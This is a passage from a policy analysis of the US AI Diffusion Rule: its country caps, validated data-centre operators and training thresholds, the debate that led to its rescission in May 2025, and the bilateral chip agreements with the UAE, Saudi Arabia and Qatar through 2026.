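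The words "in part" were meant to cover training runs split between sites. Suppose a developer needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and divides them equally between Germany, Malaysia and Indonesia. Each site performs 4 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. If the ban had covered only complete runs, the operator in Malaysia could have argued that it had not trained a controlled model. Under the actual wording, its share would have been a violation.

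Detecting the violation is harder. If the developer owns all three sites, its records might reveal the violation. If it rents from three unrelated operators, each sees a job well within the limit and has no reliable way to learn about the other two. BIS required operators to keep usage logs and check their customers, but the half-yearly reports did not include the size of training runs. BIS would have had to compare logs from several companies, but had no routine procedure for this.

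The ban also permitted a considerable amount of training. Operators could fine-tune a controlled model (train it further for a particular purpose) with up to 25 per cent of the operations used in its original training. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit was 5 × 10²⁵, or two and a half times the estimate for GPT-4's entire training. A developer could also start from an open model. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a closed model built that way became controlled only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

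The ban covered only controlled models, so it would also have narrowed as open models improved and BIS released weaker closed models from control. It is unclear whether an operator could have trained a model above the threshold for a developer that planned to publish the weights, because Supplement No. 10 ended with an exemption for intentionally publishing weights.

BIS expressly allowed operators to rent out chips for running finished models, and would prohibit this only if it imposed the same restriction on data centres in the United States. The ban only partly closed the loophole through which Chinese companies rented chips abroad, which Gibson Dunn says the rule was meant to close. A validated operator in Malaysia could not have trained a 10²⁶-operation closed model for a Chinese company, but the ban did not prevent it from training a smaller one. US restrictions on military and other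 forbidden uses still applied.

BIS also made operators responsible for ensuring that nobody used their chips for human rights abuses or repression, including censorship and unlawful surveillance. This requirement came closer to supervising what people did with AI than anything else in the supplement. A cloud company can act on a complaint or news report about a customer, but it usually can't see what a customer's model is doing, and BIS did not specify how operators should detect such uses.

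### Where the host government came in

A host government could influence how many chips its country received by giving the United States the assurances needed for up to double its allocation, and by making an arrangement that opened the national route to its own companies.

The idea of host assurances predates the tiers. When BIS opened the VEU programme to data centres in 2024, the trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would need to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure". Neither that phrase nor the 2025 rule gave governments much detail about what to promise.

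The White House was somewhat more specific, saying that governments that signed would align their "export control, clean energy, and technology security efforts" with those of the United States. Export control and technology security concern the security of chips, while clean energy concerns how a country powers its data centres. The White House also spoke of shared values in the development and use of AI, but it did not say that a government would have to license large training runs, test models for dangerous abilities or inspect developers. Introducing such rules would not have entitled a country to more chips.

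BIS published a list for countries that had given assurances, but the list was empty. Four months later it dropped the rule, and the United States pursued chip supply through agreements with individual governments instead. No country was ever added to the list, so it is impossible to know how demanding the United States would have been about the assurances. The reward for giving them, a doubled allocation, was modest, since one national operator at the 2027 ceiling would have brought in more than six times as many chips as the doubling.

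The requirement for national operators is less clear, because BIS described it in two ways. In the main text, it wrote that the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a national operator. In Supplement No. 10, it made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility for companies in the middle tier. The most natural reading of the two together is that a middle-tier company, such as a Malaysian one, needed its government to have such an arrangement, while BIS had discretion over whether to require one for a top-tier company using the national route.

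Universal operators needed no such arrangement. An American cloud company could notify BIS and build in a middle-tier country whose government had promised nothing, as long as the company kept to the 25 and 7 per cent limits. If an arrangement existed and either side cancelled it, BIS could revoke the status of the national operators there and, "as appropriate", the right of universal operators to work in the country. This gave the United States some leverage over governments that had signed an arrangement, but less over those that had not.

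The two routes therefore put unequal pressure on host governments. A government that wanted to build up its own data centre companies had a strong reason to negotiate, but one that was content to host American companies, tax them and sell them electricity could have stayed out of the scheme.

### A total for one country

In 2027, a hypothetical middle-tier country has used its basic allocation, and two national operators have reached their ceilings there. Three universal operators, each owning one million H100-equivalents worldwide, have each placed 7 per cent of them in the country.

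| Route | Calculation | H100-equivalents | Did Supplement No. 10 apply? | Did the host government have to make a commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP ÷ 15,832 | 49,900 | No | No |
| Two national operators | 2 × 5.064 billion TPP ÷ 15,832 | 639,700 | Yes | Yes, if they were middle-tier companies |
| Three universal operators | 3 × 7% × 1,000,000 | 210,000 | Yes | No |
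| Total | | 899,600 | | |

The country would have about 900,000 H100-equivalents, 18 times its allocation. These would need about 1.1 gigawatts, not counting cooling and networking, based on the power consumption that Sastry and colleagues give for H100 servers. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Small orders and chips delivered before 2025 would add to this total.

These assumptions are not extreme, since the White House expected 7 per cent of a universal operator's capacity to amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips", which would take a much larger company than the ones in this example. BIS set no maximum number of validated operators per country. A third national operator would have added 320,000 H100-equivalents, if all four departments agreed. In practice, a country's maximum capacity depended on how many applicants the committee was willing to approve.

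The allocation therefore capped capacity that the United States had not vetted, which in this example is less than 6 per cent of the total. The rule would have done little to reassure someone who feared that a large amount of computing power in one place was dangerous in itself. It would have done more to address the fear that careless or hostile operators would control that power, because nearly all of it would have belonged to companies that had accepted inspections.

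About 260,000 of the 900,000 chips would have required no commitment from the host government, counting the ordinary licences and the three universal operators. A country could therefore have hosted more than five times the allocation however weakly it supervised AI.

### Whether operators can do a state's work

BIS had practical reasons to rely on operators. Most middle-tier governments had no officials who tracked AI chips, and creating an agency to do this takes years. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the caps "an admission of the practical limits of enforcement". It argues that the United States could not police every site, so it tried to reduce the number of loose chips and direct the rest to places that could be audited. A data centre company already controls access to its sites and keeps the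 logs and invoices, so a ministry starting from nothing would have to get access and records from the company anyway.

A universal operator caught diverting chips in one country also risked losing its status in every country, which would put up to a quarter of its computing power under ordinary licensing. The conditions would probably have secured chips better than the supervision that most middle-tier states could have offered in 2025. This is a judgement about the rule's design, because no operator ever had to work under the enforced rule.

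The host state could still have undermined the arrangement. BIS officials have no police powers in Malaysia or the Emirates, so they could inspect a data centre there only if the operator let them in and the government did not object. National applicants had to list their customers unless a "legal prohibition" prevented it, so a country with a strict secrecy law could have concealed the clients of its data centres, much as offshore financial centres have concealed account holders. The half-yearly reports had to include customer lists only "as appropriate", which might have allowed the same concealment.

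A government could also seize the chips. BIS told operators to have procedures against seizure, but a company's security could not stop an army. Once a state had seized a data centre, the United States could revoke the operator's status and stop further deliveries, but the chips already there would keep working until they wore out. The certification schemes proposed in 2023 and 2024 had the same weakness. Validated sites increased the possible loss, because one site could hold several times more chips than the host country could have bought under its allocation.

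The conditions on operators did not substitute for government supervision of AI safety. Validated operators did not have to test models for dangerous abilities, ask whether their customers had done so, or report accidents to anyone. BIS dealt with the danger from the largest closed models by moving their training to top-tier countries, but it had not made AI safety supervision a condition of top-tier status either. It left supervision of models below the threshold to host governments, which could choose not to do any. An operator could have passed every audit while a customer trained a model that helped people make biological weapons, if the model was small enough and the operator did not know.

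Chips bought outside the validated routes had even less supervision. A company that the committee had rejected could still buy chips under the country's allocation, with no FedRAMP assessor, no half-yearly count and, by default, no ban on training above the threshold. The host government might then have been the only authority monitoring what the company trained.

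## January to May 2025: objections to the tiers and the decision to drop them

BIS published the diffusion rule five days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. During those four months, companies and the affected governments argued about what the caps would do. BIS dropped the rule two days before the deadline, so nobody could check the predictions. How governments and companies acted in the meantime is also weak evidence of the caps' effects. For example, no government gave the assurances that could have doubled its allocation, but a government that expected the new administration to abandon the rule had good reason to wait.

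Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the research organisation RAND, presented the rule as an attempt to preserve the lead of the United States and its partners and limit security risks while still letting useful AI spread, goals that seem to conflict. The rule would do this by managing who received computing power, a policy tool that Heim had examined in the 2024 paper with Sastry. Gina Raimondo, the outgoing Commerce Secretary, offered a similar defence, quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. She expected the rule to build "a trusted technology ecosystem" without stifling innovation. Most critics also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but they objected to the caps and to the list of countries that faced them.

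### Would the caps have constrained anyone?

The most detailed public estimates came from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centres and sells its research to subscribers. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, found that developers were building about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024. They saw no use for so much capacity in one place except AI. At the power consumption that Sastry and colleagues give for H100 servers, it could run about 2.4 million H100s:

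3,000 MW ÷ (25 MW ÷ 20,000 chips) = 2.4 million chips

That is 48 times Malaysia's basic allocation. Developers often announce more than they build, but even a tenth of this capacity would have far exceeded the allocation, so most of the chips would have had to go to validated operators.

Malaysia was unusual. Patel and colleagues expected all middle-tier countries together to buy more than 5 gigawatts of chips by 2027. That is about 4 million H100s, fewer than the 6 million or so that 120 full allocations would have allowed. But a country could not use another's allocation, and demand was concentrated in a few places. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) judged that the cap would have left room for much of the commercial demand in most countries, but that India would have reached it quickly. According to Patel and colleagues,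 one company could have used up a country's allocation with a cluster of about 13,000 GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip, costing around $1 billion.

The limits on universal operators would have affected few companies. Patel and colleagues expected the largest American cloud companies to stay within the 25 per cent limit for the middle tier as a whole. However, Microsoft's plans for Malaysia came close to the 7 per cent limit for a single country, and Oracle's plans far exceeded the limits.

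Glueck (2025) wrote *America Last* as an executive vice president of Oracle, which had a direct commercial interest in its objections. Glueck divided the overall limit of 25 per cent by the limit of 7 per cent per country and concluded that the rule reduced 143 middle-tier countries to about three and a half. This assumes that a company puts the full 7 per cent in every country it enters. It could instead have put 1 per cent in each of 25 countries, and other suppliers could have served the rest under the country allocations.

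Glueck had a stronger argument against using percentages at all. A given number of chips in a country is either dangerous or not, but a company could have been allowed to send more abroad by installing more in the United States, even if those chips were used for video games. Conditions in the host country made no difference to the percentage. Carnegie also wanted to abolish the 7 per cent limit, because it thought the security requirements and the 25 per cent limit already provided most of the protection.

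### Would capped countries have bought Chinese chips?

A government that bought Chinese chips would have escaped both the cap and the American inspections. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* predicted that the rule would push middle-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft reported that its customers in those countries already worried that they could not count on buying enough American computing capacity, and it compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G mobile networks. Oracle's Glueck argued that buyers could make up for weaker Chinese chips by connecting more of them, and that their orders would mean Beijing no longer needed to subsidise its chipmakers. Both companies rented out the computing power that the caps would have limited, and neither named a customer that had switched to Chinese chips.

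Nvidia, which had the most to lose from limits on chip sales, called the rule "misguided" and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. The company also complained that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers, though BIS had largely dealt with that problem through its exception for graphics cards.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued for keeping and strengthening the rule. It also argued that there were too few chips and too little electrical equipment to build data centres in the United States and abroad at the same time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, therefore stood to gain if more of the chips stayed in the United States.

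Anthropic's comment compares Huawei's Ascend 910C with Nvidia's GB200. The Huawei chip performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draws 750 watts, while the Nvidia chip performs 2,500 trillion and draws 1,200. A buyer would therefore need about 3.2 times as many Huawei chips and twice as much electricity for the same theoretical performance. A Gulf state with cheap power might have accepted that. It would have had more trouble getting the chips, because by Anthropic's account only about a fifth of the Ascend 910Bs produced were free of defects. The software for Chinese chips was also years behind. Large-scale substitution was therefore probably less of a threat in early 2025 than Microsoft and Oracle suggested, although a cap lasting until 2027 would have given Chinese manufacturers time to improve.

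Both sides cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released its R1 model a week after BIS announced the rule. Glueck saw R1 as a sign that better training methods could make up for weaker hardware. Anthropic pointed out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the chip embargo the company's main constraint and had estimated that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones. Both points can be true, since an embargo can raise a developer's costs without stopping it. More efficient training also meant that a middle-tier country could do more with 50,000 American chips than BIS had assumed, which made the cap less effective whether or not anyone bought from Huawei.

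Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, thought the debate had overlooked another possibility, that a group of middle-tier states might jointly pursue a "Third Way" instead of choosing between the United States and China. But they would still have needed chips, which no other country could supply on a similar scale.

### What did it cost to divide allies?

The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's economic and security interest. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 member states outside the top tier and reports members' concern that the division would harm the single market. A German company could have received H100s freely in Munich but would have needed a licence,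 an exception or validated status to move them to its own offices in Warsaw.

*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, warned that the rule would discourage leading companies from building data centres in Poland and might force the country to import the most advanced models. It also expected tension within the EU. Microsoft, which had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, wrote that Polish leaders were asking why their country was in the second tier. According to Glueck, a leaked draft had placed 20 countries in the top tier, including Poland and Switzerland, but both were off the list about two weeks later.

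India and Israel also complained, according to Carnegie. It recommended giving India a higher cap and moving Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU into the top tier, arguing that such countries posed little risk of smuggling and were important markets for American cloud companies. Carnegie also wanted the United States to tell governments that they could earn promotion. It thought a vague promise would be enough, because spelling out the required reforms would weaken the US negotiating position.

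It is harder to judge how much the tiers reduced cooperation with the United States. The country depended most on the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them away from China, and all four were in the top tier. Carnegie warned that Japan and the Netherlands might stop helping, but it was discussing a harsher policy that would have restricted them too. Governments outside the top tier had less help to withhold. The tiers did diplomatic harm, but they probably did not threaten the controls on China.

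No government had made commitments by May, so there was little benefit to weigh against that drawback. Anthropic proposed asking more of governments. Any country at high risk of smuggling would need an agreement with the United States before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. Its government would have to align its export controls with US controls, act against smuggling or remote access from China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. This would have narrowed the gap that the diffusion rule left for universal operators.

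All of those conditions concern chip security. None of the four companies asked host governments to check whether models trained on their territory were safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, did connect export controls to those risks. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) discussed how the controls related to a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. It is dated 14 May, the day after BIS announced that it was dropping the rule.

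### Could BIS have run a worldwide licence system?

Carnegie described how slow licensing could be. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State could each vote to refuse an application or attach conditions, and a dispute could in theory reach the president. The Biden administration had needed months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company. Carnegie argued that without general policies to guide officials, thousands of applications would be "a recipe for exporting nothing at all".

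That warning applied mainly to a system in which the United States negotiated separately with every country. The diffusion rule's exceptions and published caps would have settled many cases in advance. Carnegie also explained why a shorter list of controlled countries might create more work in the long run. BIS had extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly out of concern about diversion to China, and smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. If BIS added Malaysia and Thailand to the list, smugglers could move to India or Latin America.

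The exception for small orders saved BIS paperwork but relied on BIS knowing who owned each buyer. Patel and colleagues expected smugglers to set up networks of shell companies, as Huawei had done to obtain other chip technology, and doubted that the US government could stop them. Anthropic wanted the limit lowered from 1,700 H100s a year, a quantity it valued at about $40 million. Carnegie suggested a limit of about 300 that would double each year for three years as chips improved, reaching about 2,400, which is more than the original 1,700.

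Some of the technical requirements were also hard to apply. Developers often train models on text written by other models. If text from a closed model accounted for more than 10 per cent of the training operations, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that text towards the 10²⁶ threshold. Patel and colleagues knew of no reliable way to measure those operations. Glueck pointed out that FedRAMP High, the security standard for validated data centres, required a location under US jurisdiction, so no data centre abroad could meet it. Because the programme was designed for foreign sites, BIS would presumably have had to waive the location requirement.

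Microsoft and Anthropic disagreed about the caps, but both wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources. Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards and use restrictions but remove the quantity limits. That would have suited Microsoft, which could afford the standards more easily than smaller rivals could. Patel and colleagues had already called the rule "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Microsoft's version could have protected chips from theft, but it would have let a country with no AI oversight host any amount of computing power in secure buildings.

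Timing was also in dispute. Glueck wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and consult industry, and saw no AI crisis too urgent to wait 90 days. A group of Republican senators asked Trump to rescind the rule, warning of stalled investments and lost partnerships in a letter quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*. Anthropic opposed any pause because it believed that Chinese firms were stockpiling chips before the May deadline. The figures in its comment do not establish this, since they cover chipmaking equipment and Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, which Chinese firms had bought ahead of other restrictions.

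Nvidia's accusation of "tall tales" also had some basis. Anthropic cited processors hidden in a false pregnancy bump as an example of inventive smuggling, but its footnote leads to a 2022 report about Intel desktop processors. Its comment also cited much larger cases, including a Singapore prosecution over $390 million worth of servers.

### The announcement of 13 May

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave reasons that closely matched the complaints from companies and from governments left out of the top tier. According to the announcement, the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads the bureau, told enforcement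 officials not to enforce the rule. The announcement did not discuss how to stop a country with weak oversight from building up large training capacity.

BIS promised a replacement but, as the law firm Baker McKenzie observed, gave no timetable and did not describe the contents. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that officials also planned new controls on countries with a history of diverting chips to China, but the announcement of 13 May included none. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for the replacement to keep two parts of the old rule: provisions encouraging companies to keep most of their frontier training capacity in the United States, and strong security requirements at data centres abroad.

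BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) summarises them:

| Document | Main content |
|---|---|
| Policy statement on AI training | Supplying chips to train models for companies based in China, other D:5 countries or Macau may require a licence if the supplier knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence |
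| Guidance on diversion | Warning signs of smuggling, and checks that exporters should make on new customers and on companies that rent out computing power |
| Guidance on Chinese chips | A presumption that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D fall under a ban on dealing in goods connected with an export violation |

The policy statement also covered support from US citizens and companies, and chips already installed in a data centre if their user or purpose changed. BIS warned that training such models could put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named parties, even if the company had broken no US rule.

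The diffusion rule had restricted training by size, whatever the model was for. The policy statement had no size threshold and depended instead on the model's purpose and what the supplier knew about it. A Malaysian operator could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company for a commercial chatbot of any size, unless it knew of a military or weapons use. An article in the National Law Review went further, arguing that after formal rescission no US export control would restrict the rental of computing power, so lawfully acquired chips could serve AI development in China. In April, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had proposed a partial remedy if the government weakened the rule's protections, which was to make chip licences conditional on operators checking the identity of customers who use frontier-scale computing power.

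In its guidance on Huawei, BIS threatened penalties to deter countries from turning to Chinese chips. It argued that Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology and without permission, so anyone who used them risked breaking US law. It exempted people who obtained a chip only to test its capabilities. A bank or cloud company that needs American suppliers would take the threat seriously, but a government determined to build its own AI capacity might not.

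### A rule still in the regulations

BIS had announced only that it intended to rescind the rule. An agency normally removes a regulation by publishing another one, and until BIS did so, the tiers, caps and control on model weights remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Some press reports nonetheless treated the rule as already gone. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), for example, said that the Commerce Department "has rescinded" it.

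Companies had to decide whether to follow the published rule or the BIS press release on enforcement. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes Felice Laird, a trade compliance consultant and former Commerce Department official, who found the situation "really scary" and would have advised clients to comply with the rules as published. BIS could change its enforcement policy as easily as it had announced it, which would have left an exporter that had exceeded a country's cap with little defense except the press release.

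Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that the new guidance required more checks on customers and suppliers, even as it opened the way to work in countries that the rule would have limited. The older licence requirements also remained in force, including those for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The diffusion rule's exception for small orders would have relaxed these slightly, but the announcement did not make clear whether exporters could still use the exception while BIS declined to enforce the limits that came with it.

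A year later the rule's text was still in place. At Senator Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can overturn them. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) accepted the Commerce Department's position that it had only begun to rescind the rule, so there was no final decision to review. But the law firm Pillsbury reports that GAO treated the instruction not to enforce the rule as a rule in its own right, which BIS had not sent to Congress.

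The same month, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), BIS reminded exporters that pre-2025 controls still applied, including licence requirements for companies headquartered in China and other D:5 countries.

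## May 2025 to November 2026: chip supply through agreements with individual governments

BIS promised a replacement for the diffusion rule in May 2025 but had not published one by November 2026. Meanwhile, the Trump administration negotiated with governments one at a time, starting in the Gulf. Kessler had spoken of sharing American AI with "trusted foreign countries". The law firm Steptoe quoted him and noted speculation that chip controls would become part of trade negotiations, which it thought might give countries outside the top tier better access.

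The United States could bargain like this only with governments whose companies needed licences. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, explains that BIS was enforcing only the pre-2025 licence requirements for the most advanced chips. Those requirements covered the Gulf states but not Malaysia, so Malaysian data centre companies again faced no cap on their purchases, as in 2024.

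### The United Arab Emirates

On 15 May 2025, the day exporters would have had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the first phase of a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus with American partners, starting with 1 gigawatt of a planned 5. Five gigawatts would power about 4 million H100s, or 80 times the UAE's allocation under the diffusion rule, based on Sastry and colleagues' power figures and excluding power for cooling and networking.

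PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives a limit of 500,000 chips a year to the UAE until 2027, five times the number in earlier talks. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, and much of the rest would go to American companies' data centres in the region. The first permits specified none for G42. The UAE was to match the chip exports with investment in the United States.

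These announcements gave quantities in chips, whereas the diffusion rule set its limits in TPP. Patel and colleagues estimated that about 13,000 GB300s would use up a country allocation, which makes each GB300 equivalent to about 3.8 H100s. If all the chips were GB300s, G42's share would be about 384,000 H100-equivalents a year. Under the rule, G42 could have installed about 320,000 H100-equivalents in total in the UAE by 2027 as a national validated operator.

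G42's first approval was smaller. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, issued on 19 November 2025, the company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 134,000 H100-equivalents. That was still 2.7 times the old country allocation. Suppose that each chip has a peak speed of 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, Anthropic's figure for the similar GB200, and sustains 40 per cent of it:

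35,000 × 2,500 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

A training run at that speed passes 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. Under the diffusion rule, a validated operator in the UAE would have needed BIS's permission to train a closed model of that size. The Commerce Department's statement mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but no limit on training. It also describes BIS as still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, so officials may have approved the sale before settling the details.

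The chips took months to arrive. SceneNow's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026), published by the end of May, reports the first shipment and says that the campus's first 200 megawatts were expected to start up soon. It is unclear how many chips the country had received by late 2026.

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of close partners, and let the most important buyers there receive advanced chips without a licence. It named the country's government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its subsidiary Core42; and eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence, and the older bans on particular uses and users still apply to everyone.

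BIS set no limit on how many chips the listed users could buy. A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, and the Secretary of Commerce consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser and decides within 30 days. Validated status had required four departments to agree unanimously. The July rule also omits the annual FedRAMP assessments, half-yearly chip counts and training limits that validated operators would have faced, although the unpublished agreement between the governments may cover some of these.

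G42 and Core42 will lose their places on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS wants them to become American companies by then or reapply, but the rule does not define what would make them American. Moving to the United States would give American officials more direct control over G42 than an Emirati promise could, but it would not by itself add any safety checks on the models that G42 or its customers trained.

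In explaining the decision, BIS praised the UAE's export controls and cited its investments in the United States and its help in the war with Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the wider chip access as a reward for that help. BIS did not mention how the UAE supervises AI developers.

The war also changed the plans for the campus. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters about a rethink of how and where to build it (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single campus. This protects the chips better against missiles, but it gives inspectors more places to visit and developers a reason to get better at splitting training runs between sites.

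### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025, Humain received the same approval as G42, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent. The Qatari newspaper The Peninsula reports that Humain announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units within three years. Humain was also planning data centres in the United States, where its chips would need no export licence.

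By late 2026 Humain had installed some hardware. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports a late-August announcement that systems with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, were serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". Humain was therefore already renting computing power to users abroad. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in October Humain agreed with Nvidia to deploy about 27,000 more chips. That is less than a twentieth of the 600,000, and the large deployments will not begin until mid-2027.

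American companies will use much of the Saudi capacity. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts in the October plan are for an unnamed US customer. Elon Musk has also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain.

The Saudi government gave the United States formal assurances before Humain could buy advanced chips, according to a US document that Reuters described in March 2026. Neither government has published the assurances. Saudi buyers did not get the licence-free access that BIS gave to the UAE.

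Qatar reached an agreement with the United States on 23 November 2026. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. A third are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The buyers must control physical and remote access to the chips and check who their customers are. The department said these requirements are similar to those in its earlier deals in the region. This comparison is the best public indication of what the Emirati and Saudi companies agreed to.

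### What the United States asked for

The published terms allow only a partial comparison with the conditions for middle-tier countries in the diffusion rule:

| | Diffusion rule | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 49,900 H100-equivalents per country, plus the chips of validated operators | Reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year; no published limit for listed users since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents in the first approval for Humain | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 |
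| Main operators | Licensed buyers and validated operators | G42, Core42 and eight American companies | Humain | QAI and American companies |
| Security terms | Published in detail for validated operators | Mostly unpublished | Unpublished | Published in outline |
| Investment in the United States | Not a condition | Part of the agreement | Part of the agreement | Part of a separate economic partnership |
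| Published limit on large training runs | Yes, for validated operators | None | None | None |

The United States mainly asked for investment and for protection against the diversion of chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the May 2025 framework as a way to secure "AI models, semiconductors and data" while encouraging investment in both countries. Securing a model here means preventing its theft. None of the published terms require a Gulf government to license large training runs, test models or inspect developers.

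Most of the chips in the UAE and Qatar agreements are to go to American operators, much as the diffusion rule's universal validated status would have favoured American cloud companies. US officials can act at home against an American company that runs a data centre abroad, so they depend less on the host government. However, the Gulf states' own companies receive enough chips to train large models. QAI's 100,000 chips would equal about 384,000 H100s if they were all GB300s.

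### The draft rule of March 2026 and the exports programme

The Commerce Department did consider turning its approach in the Gulf into a general rule. Alper and Nellis, who saw a draft and reported on it for Reuters on 5 March 2026, describe requirements that rose with the number of chips:

| Number of chips | Requirements under discussion |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Possibly a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that kept them from joining a cluster |
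| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Possibly investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees, by the host country |

The draft also covered allies. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have needed permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. The department confirmed the discussions but rejected any comparison with the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it wanted to formalise the approach it took in its Middle East agreements.

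In some ways the draft would have put more pressure on potential compute havens than the diffusion rule did. A foreign company could not have bought tens of thousands of chips unless its government had made commitments, whereas the diffusion rule would have let a country import 49,900 H100s without any. The software condition would also have made it harder to assemble a training cluster from many small orders. But the reported demands concerned chip security and investment, and the draft did not cover model weights. For the largest purchases, a country might have been able to invest in American data centres instead of giving security guarantees.

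The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the Reuters report. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) quotes an official who said the discussions had been preliminary, but it quotes no reason for the withdrawal.

Three days later the department began a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump had launched in July 2025 to promote American AI abroad. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the department invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips with the other technology needed to use them. The analysis describes two tracks, one for stricter review of chip exports and one for promoting American technology and security standards. After the draft was withdrawn, only the promotional track had a worldwide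 programme. That track could still improve chip security, because a country that bought a package might get American security standards along with the hardware, without its government having to supervise anything.

### Direct sales to China

A third country is most useful to a Chinese developer if it has chips that the developer cannot buy at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security reduced that advantage on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. The change covered chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200.

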